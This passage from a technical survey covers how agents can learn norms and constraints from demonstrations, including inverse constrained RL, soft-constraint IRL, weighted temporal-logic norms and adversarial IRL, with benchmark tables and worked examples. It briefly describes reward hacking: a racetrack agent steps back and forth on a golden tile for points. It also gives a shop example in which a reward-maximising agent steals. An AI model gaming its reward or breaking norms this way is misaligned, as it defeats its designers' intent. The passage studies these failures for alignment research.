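
The first term raises $\zeta$ on the demonstrators' steps, and the second lowers it on the agent's. Where the agent behaves like the demonstrators, the terms cancel. If the agent takes a high-reward shortcut that no demonstrator took, $\zeta$ falls there and the next policy has to take a different route. A further term penalises outputs below 1, to keep the network from marking everything unfamiliar as forbidden.

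One test concerned reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. On a small racetrack, the agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. An unconstrained agent stepped back and forth on one tile, while the expert drove around the track as intended. The other two tests used simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which had to stay out of a region behind their starting point. ICRL matched the experts in all three tests, as did a rival method that added $\log \zeta$ to the reward and trained the network as in adversarial imitation learning.

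The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the ant's constraint to two other robots, a simple point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from ICRL allowed them to perform as well as an expert. With the rival constraints, which apparently forbade far too much, the new robots never entered the forbidden region but earned less than a robot trained without any constraint, even though that robot's episodes ended at its first violation.

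Anwar and colleagues made the transfer to the point-shaped robot easier by retraining the network on position alone, the only feature the two robots share. The constraint also happened to concern only position. A constraint on something like joint speed would have been much harder to separate from the details of the ant's body.

### How well constraint inference works

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define constraints by a cost $c$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on its expected total:

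$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon.$$

The constraint is hard when $\epsilon$ is the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft when it is higher. A soft constraint in this sense sets a budget for the total cost, whereas the penalties discussed so far subtract a fixed amount of reward for each violation. For a fixed task the two can lead to the same behaviour, because an agent that keeps to a budget acts as if each violation carried a certain penalty. But if emergencies become more common, a driver who faces a fixed penalty will speed more often, while one with a budget can't increase the total.

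Comparing the methods requires knowing the true constraints, but nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers observe. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore chose the constraints themselves and trained artificial experts to obey them. Five of their tasks use simulated robots with a forbidden region. In the other two, a car drives among recorded traffic from German motorways. It must stay below 40 m/s (144 km/h) in one task and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other.

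They compared ICRL with three alternatives. The first trains an ordinary classifier to separate expert behaviour from the agent's, the second adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward, and the third is their own Bayesian version of ICRL, which learns a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single estimate. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the agent broke the true constraint.

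| Task | ICRL | Classifier | $\log\zeta$ in the reward | Bayesian ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 58 | 100 | 39 |
| Walker | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 84 | 42 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed | 31 | 33 | 14 | 24 |
| Motorway, distance | 41 | 33 | 19 | 31 |

No method was best throughout, and an agent that breaks the speed constraint in 14% of its runs isn't fit for a real motorway. Low violation rates can also be misleading, since the method that adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward had the lowest rates on the motorway but drove very badly. It averaged a reward of about −19 in the speed task, while the others scored between −1 and 1. ICRL had a 40% violation rate with the half-cheetah, although it succeeded in Anwar and colleagues' own test, which used a version of the task with somewhat different rewards.

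The benchmark also included experts who sometimes broke the constraint. All the methods did worse as the share of demonstrations with violations rose from 20% to 80%. ICRL held up best, but it also got much worse at 80%. It can tolerate some violations because the network's output is never exactly zero, so a violation makes a constraint less likely without ruling it out.

Researchers have since made progress on several of these weaknesses. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) introduced SCOPIL, whose agent broke two constraints 0.045 and 0.042 times per game, compared with 0.52 and 1.02 for ICRL. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic to capture rules about the order of events, such as staying at the scene after an accident, whereas ICRL evaluates each step separately.

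Other papers try to reduce the amount of data needed. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers the constraints of a partner to which it is physically coupled. With two mobile arms, it got 19% of the constraint description wrong after one demonstration and 0.9% wrong after eight. Observing how the unconstrained partner responded also reduced the error, by roughly half with fixed arms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) replaces demonstrations with people's comparisons of behaviours, which are easier to collect.

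*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) aims to learn a safe policy without inferring an explicit constraint. The agent learns action values that combine expected reward with an assessment of how safe each state is. Such a policy may be enough to make one robot safe, but it gives up the main advantage of constraint inference for norms, which is a constraint that people can inspect and reuse.

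Training can be dangerous because an ICRL agent discovers many constraints by breaking them. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) proposes a way to learn constraints without exploring unsafe behaviour. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) raises the objection that ICRL needs to know the task reward separately from the safety objective. Shah and colleagues address the harder case in which the demonstrators' goals are unknown and differ from one another.

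### Learning a penalty for each violation

Glazier and colleagues ask whether people always obey the speed limit or break it in an emergency. Most people would break it, so a log that includes emergencies will contain some speeding. From such a log, Scobee and Sastry's method could only infer that there is no speed limit. Glazier and colleagues' method, MESC-IRL (maximum entropy inverse soft-constraint IRL), instead learns the size of the penalty for each violation.

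The method assumes that the demonstrators maximise the primary reward minus some penalties. Both are weighted sums of the same features, so if $w^N$ are the known weights of the primary reward and $w^C$ are the weights that explain the demonstrations, the penalties have weights

$$w^R = w^N - w^C.$$

The features include an indicator for every state and every action, as well as properties such as colour, so a penalty can attach to any of them. The learner fits the penalties by maximum causal entropy IRL, which also handles uncertain outcomes. Because the penalties enter with a minus sign, the gradient is the model's predicted feature counts minus those in the data, the reverse of the usual order. If the model predicts more speeding than occurs in the drivers' data, the penalty for speeding goes up.

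Suppose that speeding saves ten minutes on every trip. A minute is normally worth 0.1 units of primary reward, but 1 unit when a badly injured passenger is on board. If drivers speed in half of the emergencies, the penalty for speeding must equal the 10 units they gain by it. On an ordinary trip they gain only 1 unit, so the same penalty predicts that they will speed about once in 8,000 trips. A single penalty therefore explains both the obedience on ordinary trips and the exceptions in emergencies. Ordinary trips alone could not have determined its size, because penalties of 10, 20 or 100 all predict almost no speeding.

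Subtracting the primary reward deals with two problems from the Pac-Man experiment. The first is that the learned reward mixed the norm with the goal. The demonstrator gained 200 points for eating a ghost and lost 1,000 for breaking the norm, a total of −800. An accurate IRL method would learn the −800, and subtracting the known 200 would leave only the 1,000-point penalty, without any reward for dots or wins. The second problem is that the learned reward had an arbitrary scale, which made $\lambda$ hard to interpret. Penalties in MESC-IRL are in the units of the primary reward, so they don't need rescaling.

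The units can still be misleading if the demonstrators are either more or less consistent than the model assumes. In the maximum entropy model, a person who makes fewer mistakes looks like someone with a larger reward. If this makes the fitted weights twice as large, MESC-IRL will count the excess as penalties, and a careful driver will seem to have a norm against long routes.

### Tests in grid worlds

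Glazier and colleagues tested MESC-IRL in 9-by-9 grids with 92 features: 81 for the squares, 8 for the directions of movement and 3 for colours. The agent lost 4 points for each straight step, about 5.7 for each diagonal step and 50 for violating a constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. In the non-deterministic version, 10% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction.

To compare the method with Scobee and Sastry's, they needed yes-or-no answers, so they converted each penalty $r$ into a probability that the step is forbidden:

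$$P(\text{forbidden}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the primary and learned rewards. The result is better understood as a score than as a real probability, because even a step with no penalty at all gets 27%.

They then treated everything above 60% as forbidden. They tested this on a single deterministic grid with hard constraints and averaged the results over ten sets of demonstrations. MESC-IRL produced fewer false constraints than the older method when there were few demonstrations, and did about as well when there were more. Raising the cutoff above 70% reduced false constraints further but made the predicted behaviour less accurate, because the method then missed real constraints.

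The soft-constraint experiments used random grids with six blue squares, six green ones and six other penalised squares. With up to 100 demonstrations, MESC-IRL almost never added a constraint that wasn't there. This result is partly due to a lenient measure, which counts an error only if the estimated probability exceeds the true one by more than 0.2.

The 2021 paper also reports few missed constraints. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues left that measure out of their 2022 follow-up on MESC-IRL alone, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, because they considered it misleading. If a group of forbidden squares lies in a corner that no sensible route passes, the demonstrations contain no information about it, and a method that looks for the smallest explanation should not be penalized for missing it. This is a reasonable way to score algorithms, but if a user moves the goal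 into that corner, the agent will still not have learned the rule.

The grids also test soft constraints less thoroughly than the name suggests. A violation carries the same penalty as 12 straight steps, and a detour around a few squares is rarely that long. The demonstrators therefore had little reason to break a rule on purpose, and most violations probably resulted from failed moves. The tests include no case like that of the driver with an injured passenger, for whom breaking the rule is the better choice.

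### Transfer to a new grid

Because the penalties attach to features, some of them should remain valid when the layout changes. The 2022 paper tests this by learning penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid, then moving the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares. One learner started with the old penalties and another started from scratch, and both received 50 demonstrations from the new grid. Across 50 random grids, the learner with the old penalties improved faster, ended with a higher average reward and matched the demonstrations more closely.

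Only penalties on colours and directions could help here. Penalties on particular squares were out of date and had to be unlearned, so the net benefit is encouraging. The comparison is biased towards transfer, though, because the learner that used it had seen 100 demonstrations in total and the other only 50. It also doesn't show how an agent would behave in a new place before anyone had demonstrated the task there, which is when a transferable norm would be most useful.

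Glazier and colleagues say that the Pac-Man orchestrator, unlike their own method, doesn't allow users to extract the constraints or transfer them to another domain. But their method needs the full primary reward in advance and works only with discrete actions.

### Imitating human trade-offs

The 2021 paper adds a second component, for choosing between the rule and the goal. It uses multi-alternative decision field theory, the psychological model that outperformed weighted averages in the comparison described earlier. Glazier and colleagues explain the model with a student who is choosing lunch:

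| Option | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 |

At each moment, the student thinks about either taste (with probability 0.55) or health (with probability 0.45). Each option gains or loses support according to how it compares with the average of the other two. When the student thinks about taste, the burrito gains 3.5, the pasta loses 1 and the salad loses 2.5. At the next moment, each option keeps 90% of its earlier support, with a small adjustment for the support of similar options, and the student compares them again. The student chooses the leading option after a fixed time, or the first to reach a certain level of support.

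If the student considers taste and then health, the salad leads after two moments with about 0.8, but the burrito leads if the order is reversed. The same student can therefore choose differently on different days.

For the grid-world agent, the options are the available moves and the two attributes are the goal and the rule. A move's value for the goal is its probability under a policy trained on the primary reward alone. Its value for the rule is its probability under a policy trained on the primary reward minus the learned penalties. The user sets how much attention the agent gives each attribute.

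In the comparison with weighted averages, Glazier and colleagues used 200 demonstrations per grid and varied the attention weights in steps of 0.1. The agent based on decision field theory also behaved more like the demonstrators than the averaging agent did, especially when most of the attention weight was on the rule. They explain that deliberation then focuses almost entirely on the rule, whereas an average always gives the other policy some influence.

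It is less clear why the agent needs this component. The policy that represents the rule already includes the primary reward, so it makes the same trade-off as the demonstrators. Mixing it with a policy that pursues only the goal counts the goal twice. Consistent with this, both agents moved further from the demonstrations as the goal received more weight. The mixture could still help someone who wants an agent that gives the rule less weight than the demonstrators did, or who wants to predict the choices of inconsistent people.

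Glazier and colleagues emphasise predicting people. They want agents that reproduce human trade-offs, including irrational ones, so that a decision-support system can warn people about their biases. They prove that decision field theory can reproduce any pattern of choice if it has as many attributes as actions, but such a flexible model would fit rational and irrational choices equally well, so it would explain neither.

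The experiments don't test whether the agent is humanlike. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy computed by an algorithm, and short routes with few violations indicate good planning rather than human psychology. Glazier and colleagues left experiments with human decision makers to future work.

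## Weighing explicit rules that conflict

The penalties that Glazier and colleagues learned each apply to a single step, such as a move onto a blue square, but many norms concern sequences of steps. A man with a ladder in his garage may keep it if he bought it, but must return it if he borrowed it from a neighbour. The garage looks the same either way, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action gives the same score for keeping the ladder in both cases.

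*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) includes this among its main objections to learning norms as rewards. Arnold and his colleagues also objected that people can't easily read or correct a learned reward, and that it may not carry over to new situations. They were responding to a proposal by Stuart Russell and others to use IRL for "value alignment", which means getting AI systems to behave as people want.

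### Norms that depend on the past

Their counterexample has three states, like three rooms in a row. Two norms together require the agent to walk back and forth between the two ends, so the correct action in the middle room alternates between going right and going left. But for any reward that depends only on the current step, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. No such reward can therefore make the required walk better than every alternative. At most, it can make the agent indifferent between left and right in the middle room.

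Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of a fixed policy at 50%, which is too low for some fixed policies. An agent that always turns right in the middle room gets stuck between two of the rooms and breaks a norm on every visit after the first. Choosing the direction at random with equal probability lowers the failure rate to 50%, and no other fixed probability does better.

The natural reply is that the designer should add the missing information to the state. Here, one bit recording which side the agent came from makes the process Markov again, so an ordinary reward can express both norms. In the example of the man with the garage, a "borrowed" label on the ladder supplies the missing information.

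Arnold and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that, to cover every conceivable norm, each state would have to contain the agent's entire history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't generalise from one situation to another. It could instead store only the morally relevant parts of its history ("moral splitting") or merge states that are morally alike ("moral grouping"), but IRL does neither by itself. Somebody has to decide which parts of the past matter, which requires already knowing something about the norm. Even with a selective memory, the number of states grows quickly. If the man may have borrowed any of ten things, there are 1,024 versions of every state.

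The other two objections depend more on the method. Anyone can read the four weights from the Pac-Man experiment, but not the neural network in ICRL. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) say in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* that logical norms generalise to new worlds that share the same basic propositions. A linear reward also generalises to new worlds with the same features.

Explicit rules have a clearer advantage when somebody needs to correct them. Arnold and colleagues imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The penalty for getting caught stealing it is 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so an agent that maximises reward steals whenever that chance is below 30%. An IRL learner that watches this agent will learn to steal too. A learner of explicit rules could also learn bad ones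 from a thief, but a person could then tell it not to leave with unpaid goods.

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the agent maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy a set of written norms. But written norms can conflict. In one of their examples, opening a fire hydrant during a heat wave would cool the neighbourhood's children but break drought water restrictions. Kasenberg and Scheutz handle such cases by giving each norm a weight, which they infer from what people do when norms conflict.

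### The cost of breaking a rule

They write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "now and at every later step", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬speeding | The driver never speeds. |
| G (borrowed → F returned) | Whoever borrows something returns it eventually. |
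| G (accident → (atScene U helpArrived)) | After an accident, the driver stays until help arrives. |

The words in the formulas are propositions, each of which is true or false in any given state.

An agent could try to maximise its probability of satisfying all the norms. But when the norms conflict, that probability is zero whatever the agent does, so every policy ties. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the agent ignore a norm at some time steps and charge it for each one. The violation cost of a trajectory $\tau$ for a norm $\varphi$ is

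$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{J\,:\,\tau\setminus J\,\models\,\varphi}\ \sum_{t\in J}\gamma^t,$$

where $\tau\setminus J$ is the trajectory with the time steps in $J$ deleted, and $\models$ means "satisfies". If a driver speeds at steps 3 and 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the cheapest repair is to delete those two steps, at a cost of $0.9^3 + 0.9^4$, or about 1.39. Discounting keeps the cost finite even for an agent that breaks a norm forever. It also makes later violations cheaper, so speeding at step 20 costs only 0.12.

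Under this measure, the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts, so a minute of speeding past a school counts the same as a minute of speeding on an empty motorway. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that real moral norms probably don't work like this, though they believe their approach could accommodate other measures.

The wording of a rule also affects the penalty for breaking it. Suppose "borrowed" is true only when the man takes the ladder. Deleting that one step satisfies the second formula in the table, so keeping the ladder forever is penalized no more than a single step of speeding. If the rule is "never have an overdue ladder", every overdue step counts. A man who returns the ladder broken satisfies both versions. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz discuss the wider problem that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm.

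For several norms with weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the total cost is $\sum_i w_i\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_i}(\tau)$. This is linear scalarisation with one objective per norm, so it can rule out reasonable compromises.

### Planning with suspended rules

To find the best policy for given weights, the algorithm first turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads the trajectory. An automaton for the ladder norm needs to distinguish "nothing owed" from "ladder owed". Combining the environment's state with the states of all the automata gives a larger MDP, called the product. The automata provide the memory that Arnold and colleagues found missing from IRL, and an algorithm can derive them from the formulas, so nobody has to decide by hand what to remember.

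At each step in the product, the agent chooses an action $a$, observes the new state $s'$ and decides which norms to suspend. Suspending norm $i$ costs $w_i$ and leaves its automaton where it was. With $q$ for the states of the automata, the lowest expected cost satisfies

$$V(s,q,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\ \min_{z\in\{0,1\}^N}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i + \gamma \min_{a'} V(s',q',a')\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the agent suspends norm $i$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm solves this by starting from a rough estimate and updating it until it stops changing. Some product states are beyond repair, in that no amount of suspending will satisfy the norms, and these receive the maximum cost.

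### Inferring the weights

The inverse problem is to find the weights that best explain the demonstrated behaviour, given the norms. The weights can't be negative, and they must add up to 1 because only their ratios matter.

The algorithm compares two policies. The observed policy, $\pi^o$, gives equal probability to every action that the demonstrator took at least once in a given product state. In states that the demonstrator never visited, it gives equal probability to all actions. This ignores how often the demonstrator chose each action, so a driver who takes the scenic route 80% of the time has the same observed policy as one who takes it half the time, and an action taken once by mistake counts as much as one taken regularly. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, in which case any action it takes must be one of the best available, but this is a strong assumption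 for human demonstrators.

The other policy is a softened version of the optimal one for the current weights:

$$\pi^B(a\mid s,q) = \frac{e^{-\beta V(s,q,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta V(s,q,a')}}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the policy comes closer to always choosing the lowest-cost action. Softening the choice gives every action some probability and lets the algorithm compute how the policy changes with the weights.

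In each state, the algorithm measures the mismatch by KL divergence (relative entropy), $\sum_a \pi^o(a)\ln\frac{\pi^o(a)}{\pi^B(a)}$. It then searches for the weights that minimise the expected discounted sum of these mismatches along the observed policy's path, excluding states that the demonstrations never reached.

For one state, the approximate gradient with respect to $w_i$ is

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^o}[\mathrm{Viol}_i(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^B}[\mathrm{Viol}_i(a)]\right),$$

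where $\mathrm{Viol}_i(a)$ is the expected violation of norm $i$ after action $a$. If the demonstrator's actions violate a norm more than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers that norm's weight. This is close to the update in maximum entropy IRL, with violations in place of features. The gradient is approximate because a change in the weights also changes the agent's later behaviour, and so the violations themselves. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave that effect out and report that the shortcut works well in practice.

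### The grid experiment

The test environment for the algorithm is a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell, with a "bad" cell directly above it and a "good" cell above that. One norm, G goodCell, requires the agent to be in the good cell at all times, and the other, G ¬badCell, requires it to stay out of the bad cell. The norms conflict because the shortest way to the good cell leads through the bad one. Moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise take the agent in one of the other three directions.

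The best policy depends on the ratio of the second weight to the first. Below about 1.82, the agent goes straight through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5 it goes around it through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 it takes a longer route along the right side. Above 14 it does not try to reach the good cell.

Two of these thresholds are easy to explain. The route through the centre takes two more steps than the direct one and avoids one step in the bad cell, so without slips or discounting the agent would switch at a ratio of 2. An agent that stays in the good cell by pushing against the top wall slips down into the bad cell about once in 15 steps, so at a ratio near 15 that risk outweighs the benefit of being there.

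Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights for each kind of behaviour and generated ten demonstrations of ten steps. They also gave the learner two false norms, "always avoid the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell", to see whether it would reject them.

| Best behaviour | True weights (good, bad) | Recovered weights (good, bad) | Weights on the false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
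| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Along the right | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Give up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the learner almost entirely rejected the false norms and reproduced the demonstrator's policy in every cell, including some that the demonstrator never visited. In the fourth, it gave a little weight to avoiding the good cell, and its policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of $\beta$ caused these errors. The demonstrations may also have contained too little information, since the demonstrator would have behaved the same way if it had given the good cell no weight.

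The recovered weights are only accurate enough for this grid. In the first case, the true ratio is 1 and the recovered one is about 0.5, but the behaviour is the same because both are below 1.82. Suppose that in another grid the direct route crosses three bad cells and the detour takes two extra steps. Ignoring discounting, the direct route costs 1.5 under the true weights and the detour costs 1, so the demonstrator would take the detour. Under the recovered weights the costs are about 1.0 and 1.3, so the learner would take the direct route. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that more varied demonstrations would narrow the range of possible weights, and suggest that a learner could invent new dilemmas to put to people.

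The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because each norm can multiply the number of product states and doubles the number of ways to suspend norms at each step. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes the method impractical for real systems.

### Learning the rules as well

The grid experiment also relied on a list of candidate norms that included the true ones. *ILCL*, a later work, relaxes this requirement by learning the temporal-logic constraints themselves, and its experiments include a real robot that puts a peg into a shallow hole. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare norm inference with IRL and explain how norm inference can work even if the demonstrator is only maximising a reward.

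Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe a follow-up that searches for a small set of norms along with their weights, but add that the weighted LTL methods were feasible only in small domains. They replace these methods with a much simpler rule. If all demonstrators take the same action in a state, the learner treats it as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats all of those as permitted and any others as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, their agent learned to shop without violating any norms. However, the learner can't distinguish obligations from actions that are merely sensible, so if every shopper takes the shortest way to the milk, it treats that route as obligatory.

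Another way to handle conflicts is to let some rules override others. Neufeld, whose dissertation discusses the limits of LTL for reasoning about norms, uses a defeasible deontic logic. This is a logic of obligations and permissions in which an exception can override a general rule. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn rules of this kind from demonstrations. They build on ICRL but replace its constraint network with logical rules.

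Their system, which Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, describe in more detail, repeats four steps:

1. A neural network learns a policy for reaching the goal by deep Q-learning.
2. The system picks out a step that this policy considers optimal but that no expert took.
3. A program called ACUITY generalises from such steps to a rule, using inductive logic programming, a technique for finding logical rules that fit a set of examples.
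4. The system subtracts a penalty from the reward for every step that the rule forbids. Newer rules carry larger penalties.

In a traffic simulator, the system learned that a step is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction on a red light. These are first-order rules, whose variables can stand for any location, so they also apply on a different map. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) had earlier presented a method that induced rules from demonstrations in a traffic simulator and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but Deane and Ray note that such methods could learn only hard constraints.

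The difference matters when a rule has an exception. Deane and Ray moved the car to a larger, 10-by-10 grid, where the experts briefly left the road to avoid a pothole. Under a hard rule against leaving the road, the car could never reach its goal. Their system learned a further rule about the pothole, with a larger penalty than the one for leaving the road, without relearning everything from the beginning. The car then incurred the smaller penalty, drove around the pothole and returned to the road.

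Deane and Ray found that their system learned hard constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods. The evidence on exceptions is more limited, since *Symplex* illustrates them with this one scenario and gives no success rates.

The penalties also don't guarantee that the newer rule takes precedence. Suppose each step off the road carries a penalty of 5 and hitting the pothole carries a penalty of 12. The car will take a detour with two steps off the road, for a total penalty of 10, but if the detour takes three steps, the total is 15 and the car will drive into the pothole instead. The order in which the system learns two rules is also a poor guide to their importance. Exceptions tend to come after the rules they modify, but a car that learned about pedestrians first and parking second would give parking the larger penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights have a better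 basis, because they come from what demonstrators did when the norms conflicted.

These rules also don't answer the objection about memory. Each rule classifies a single state and action, so the system couldn't learn to return a borrowed ladder unless its vocabulary already included a term for "borrowed". Similarly, it could learn about the pothole only because the designers had supplied a predicate for being in front of one.

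The rules do make it easier for people to intervene. A user who sees "never leave the road" can reject it, or give an example in which leaving the road is right, and ACUITY will look for a better rule. Deane's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, reports that in Pac-Man such feedback led to more accurate rules sooner, and that the system complied with norms about as well as earlier agents with hand-written rules. A user study in the thesis found that the improvements held for real users too.

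## Adding a learned norm to a known goal: the burning warehouse

Deane and Ray's system needed a ready-made term for potholes, and the Pac-Man learner needed a feature for eaten ghosts. In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) tried to learn a norm without ready-made features like these. A robot in a burning warehouse earns reward for standing on a particular tile, while people demonstrate only how to rescue lost workers. Neural networks learn the norm and the policy from a plain description of what is in each grid cell.

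The norm is learned with adversarial IRL (AIRL), a method from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017).

### How adversarial IRL works

Maximum entropy IRL has to work out what behaviour the current reward predicts every time the reward changes. Ziebart and colleagues could do this for a road map, but it is too slow in a large environment and impossible if nobody knows the transition probabilities. AIRL avoids the calculation by training two models against each other, an idea from generative adversarial networks, which produce synthetic data such as images. The first model is a policy $\pi$. The second is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrations and not from the policy:

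$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Only $f$, the output of a neural network, is learned here. The policy's own probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is known, so the algorithm just fills it in. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ moves towards 1 on the demonstrators' steps and towards 0 on the policy's.
3. Give the policy a reward of $\log D - \log(1-D)$ for each step, and improve it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

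The reward in step 3 is simpler than it looks. Since $1-D = \pi/(e^f+\pi)$, the ratio $D/(1-D)$ is $e^f/\pi$, and therefore

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The first term is the learned reward. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, and its average is the policy's entropy, so it rewards the policy for being random. Training the policy therefore solves a maximum entropy problem with $f$ as the reward.

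If the driver chooses the scenic route 80% of the time and the policy so far chooses it 50% of the time, the best possible discriminator gives $D = 0.8/(0.8+0.5)$, or about 0.62, for the scenic route and 0.29 for the other. The rewards are then $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ and $\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.92$, which push the policy towards the scenic route. When the policy reaches 80%, $D$ is one half for both routes, both rewards are zero and learning stops. At that point $f$ is $\ln 0.8$ for the scenic route and $\ln 0.2$ for the other. The difference is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, the same weight on scenery that maximum entropy IRL gave for this driver.

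In general, at the optimum,

$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a\mid s) = A^*(s,a),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy. $A^*$ is the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also ends with a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere, and nothing can be read from it. AIRL's discriminator is equally undecided, but the reward survives in $f$ because the formula keeps the policy separate. This describes the best possible outcome, and Gleave and Toyer point out that there is no proof that training gets there.

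### A reward that doesn't depend on the map

The advantage is a poor reward to reuse in a different environment. If turning left at the church is the way home, $f$ rewards that turn, and it still rewards it after the road layout changes and the turn leads to the motorway.

The underlying problem is an ambiguity that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the best policy unchanged. Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only the term for the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that. This change to the reward is known as potential shaping, and we can't tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward contains it.

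Fu and colleagues give an example of the harm it can do. From a state S, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ leads to state B, and the agent then returns to S. The agent earns 1 point for leaving A and loses 1 for leaving B. A reward that gives 1 point for *choosing* $a$ and takes away 1 for choosing $b$ produces the same behaviour. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent with this action-based reward keeps choosing $a$, so it visits B forever.

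Their remedy is to split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The first network, $g$, receives only the current state, so it can't reward a particular action. The second, $h$, is meant to absorb the shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward is $r(s)$, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$. The two expressions have the same form, and Fu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions $g$ equals $r$ and $h$ equals $V^*$, each up to a constant. A designer can then keep $g$ and discard $h$.

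The conditions are demanding. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have only one possible outcome, and training must reach the optimum. The environment must also be "decomposable", meaning that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Gleave and Toyer show how easily an environment can fail this condition. If a robot on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square every turn, it can only go from white to black and from black to white, so no white square is linked to a black one. A learned reward could then add a bonus to every white square without affecting the robot's behaviour, because the robot lands on white every second turn whatever it does. Allowing the robot to stay where it is links all the squares.

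It is unclear how often real tasks meet the last condition. Fu and colleagues say all their test environments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not establish whether standard benchmarks such as Atari games do. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes theoretical cases in which an environment is decomposable but AIRL still can't remove the shaping. It replaces the condition with one on the rank of the transition probability matrix. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees transfer to any environment only when the learner has seen at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. With a single expert, its guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

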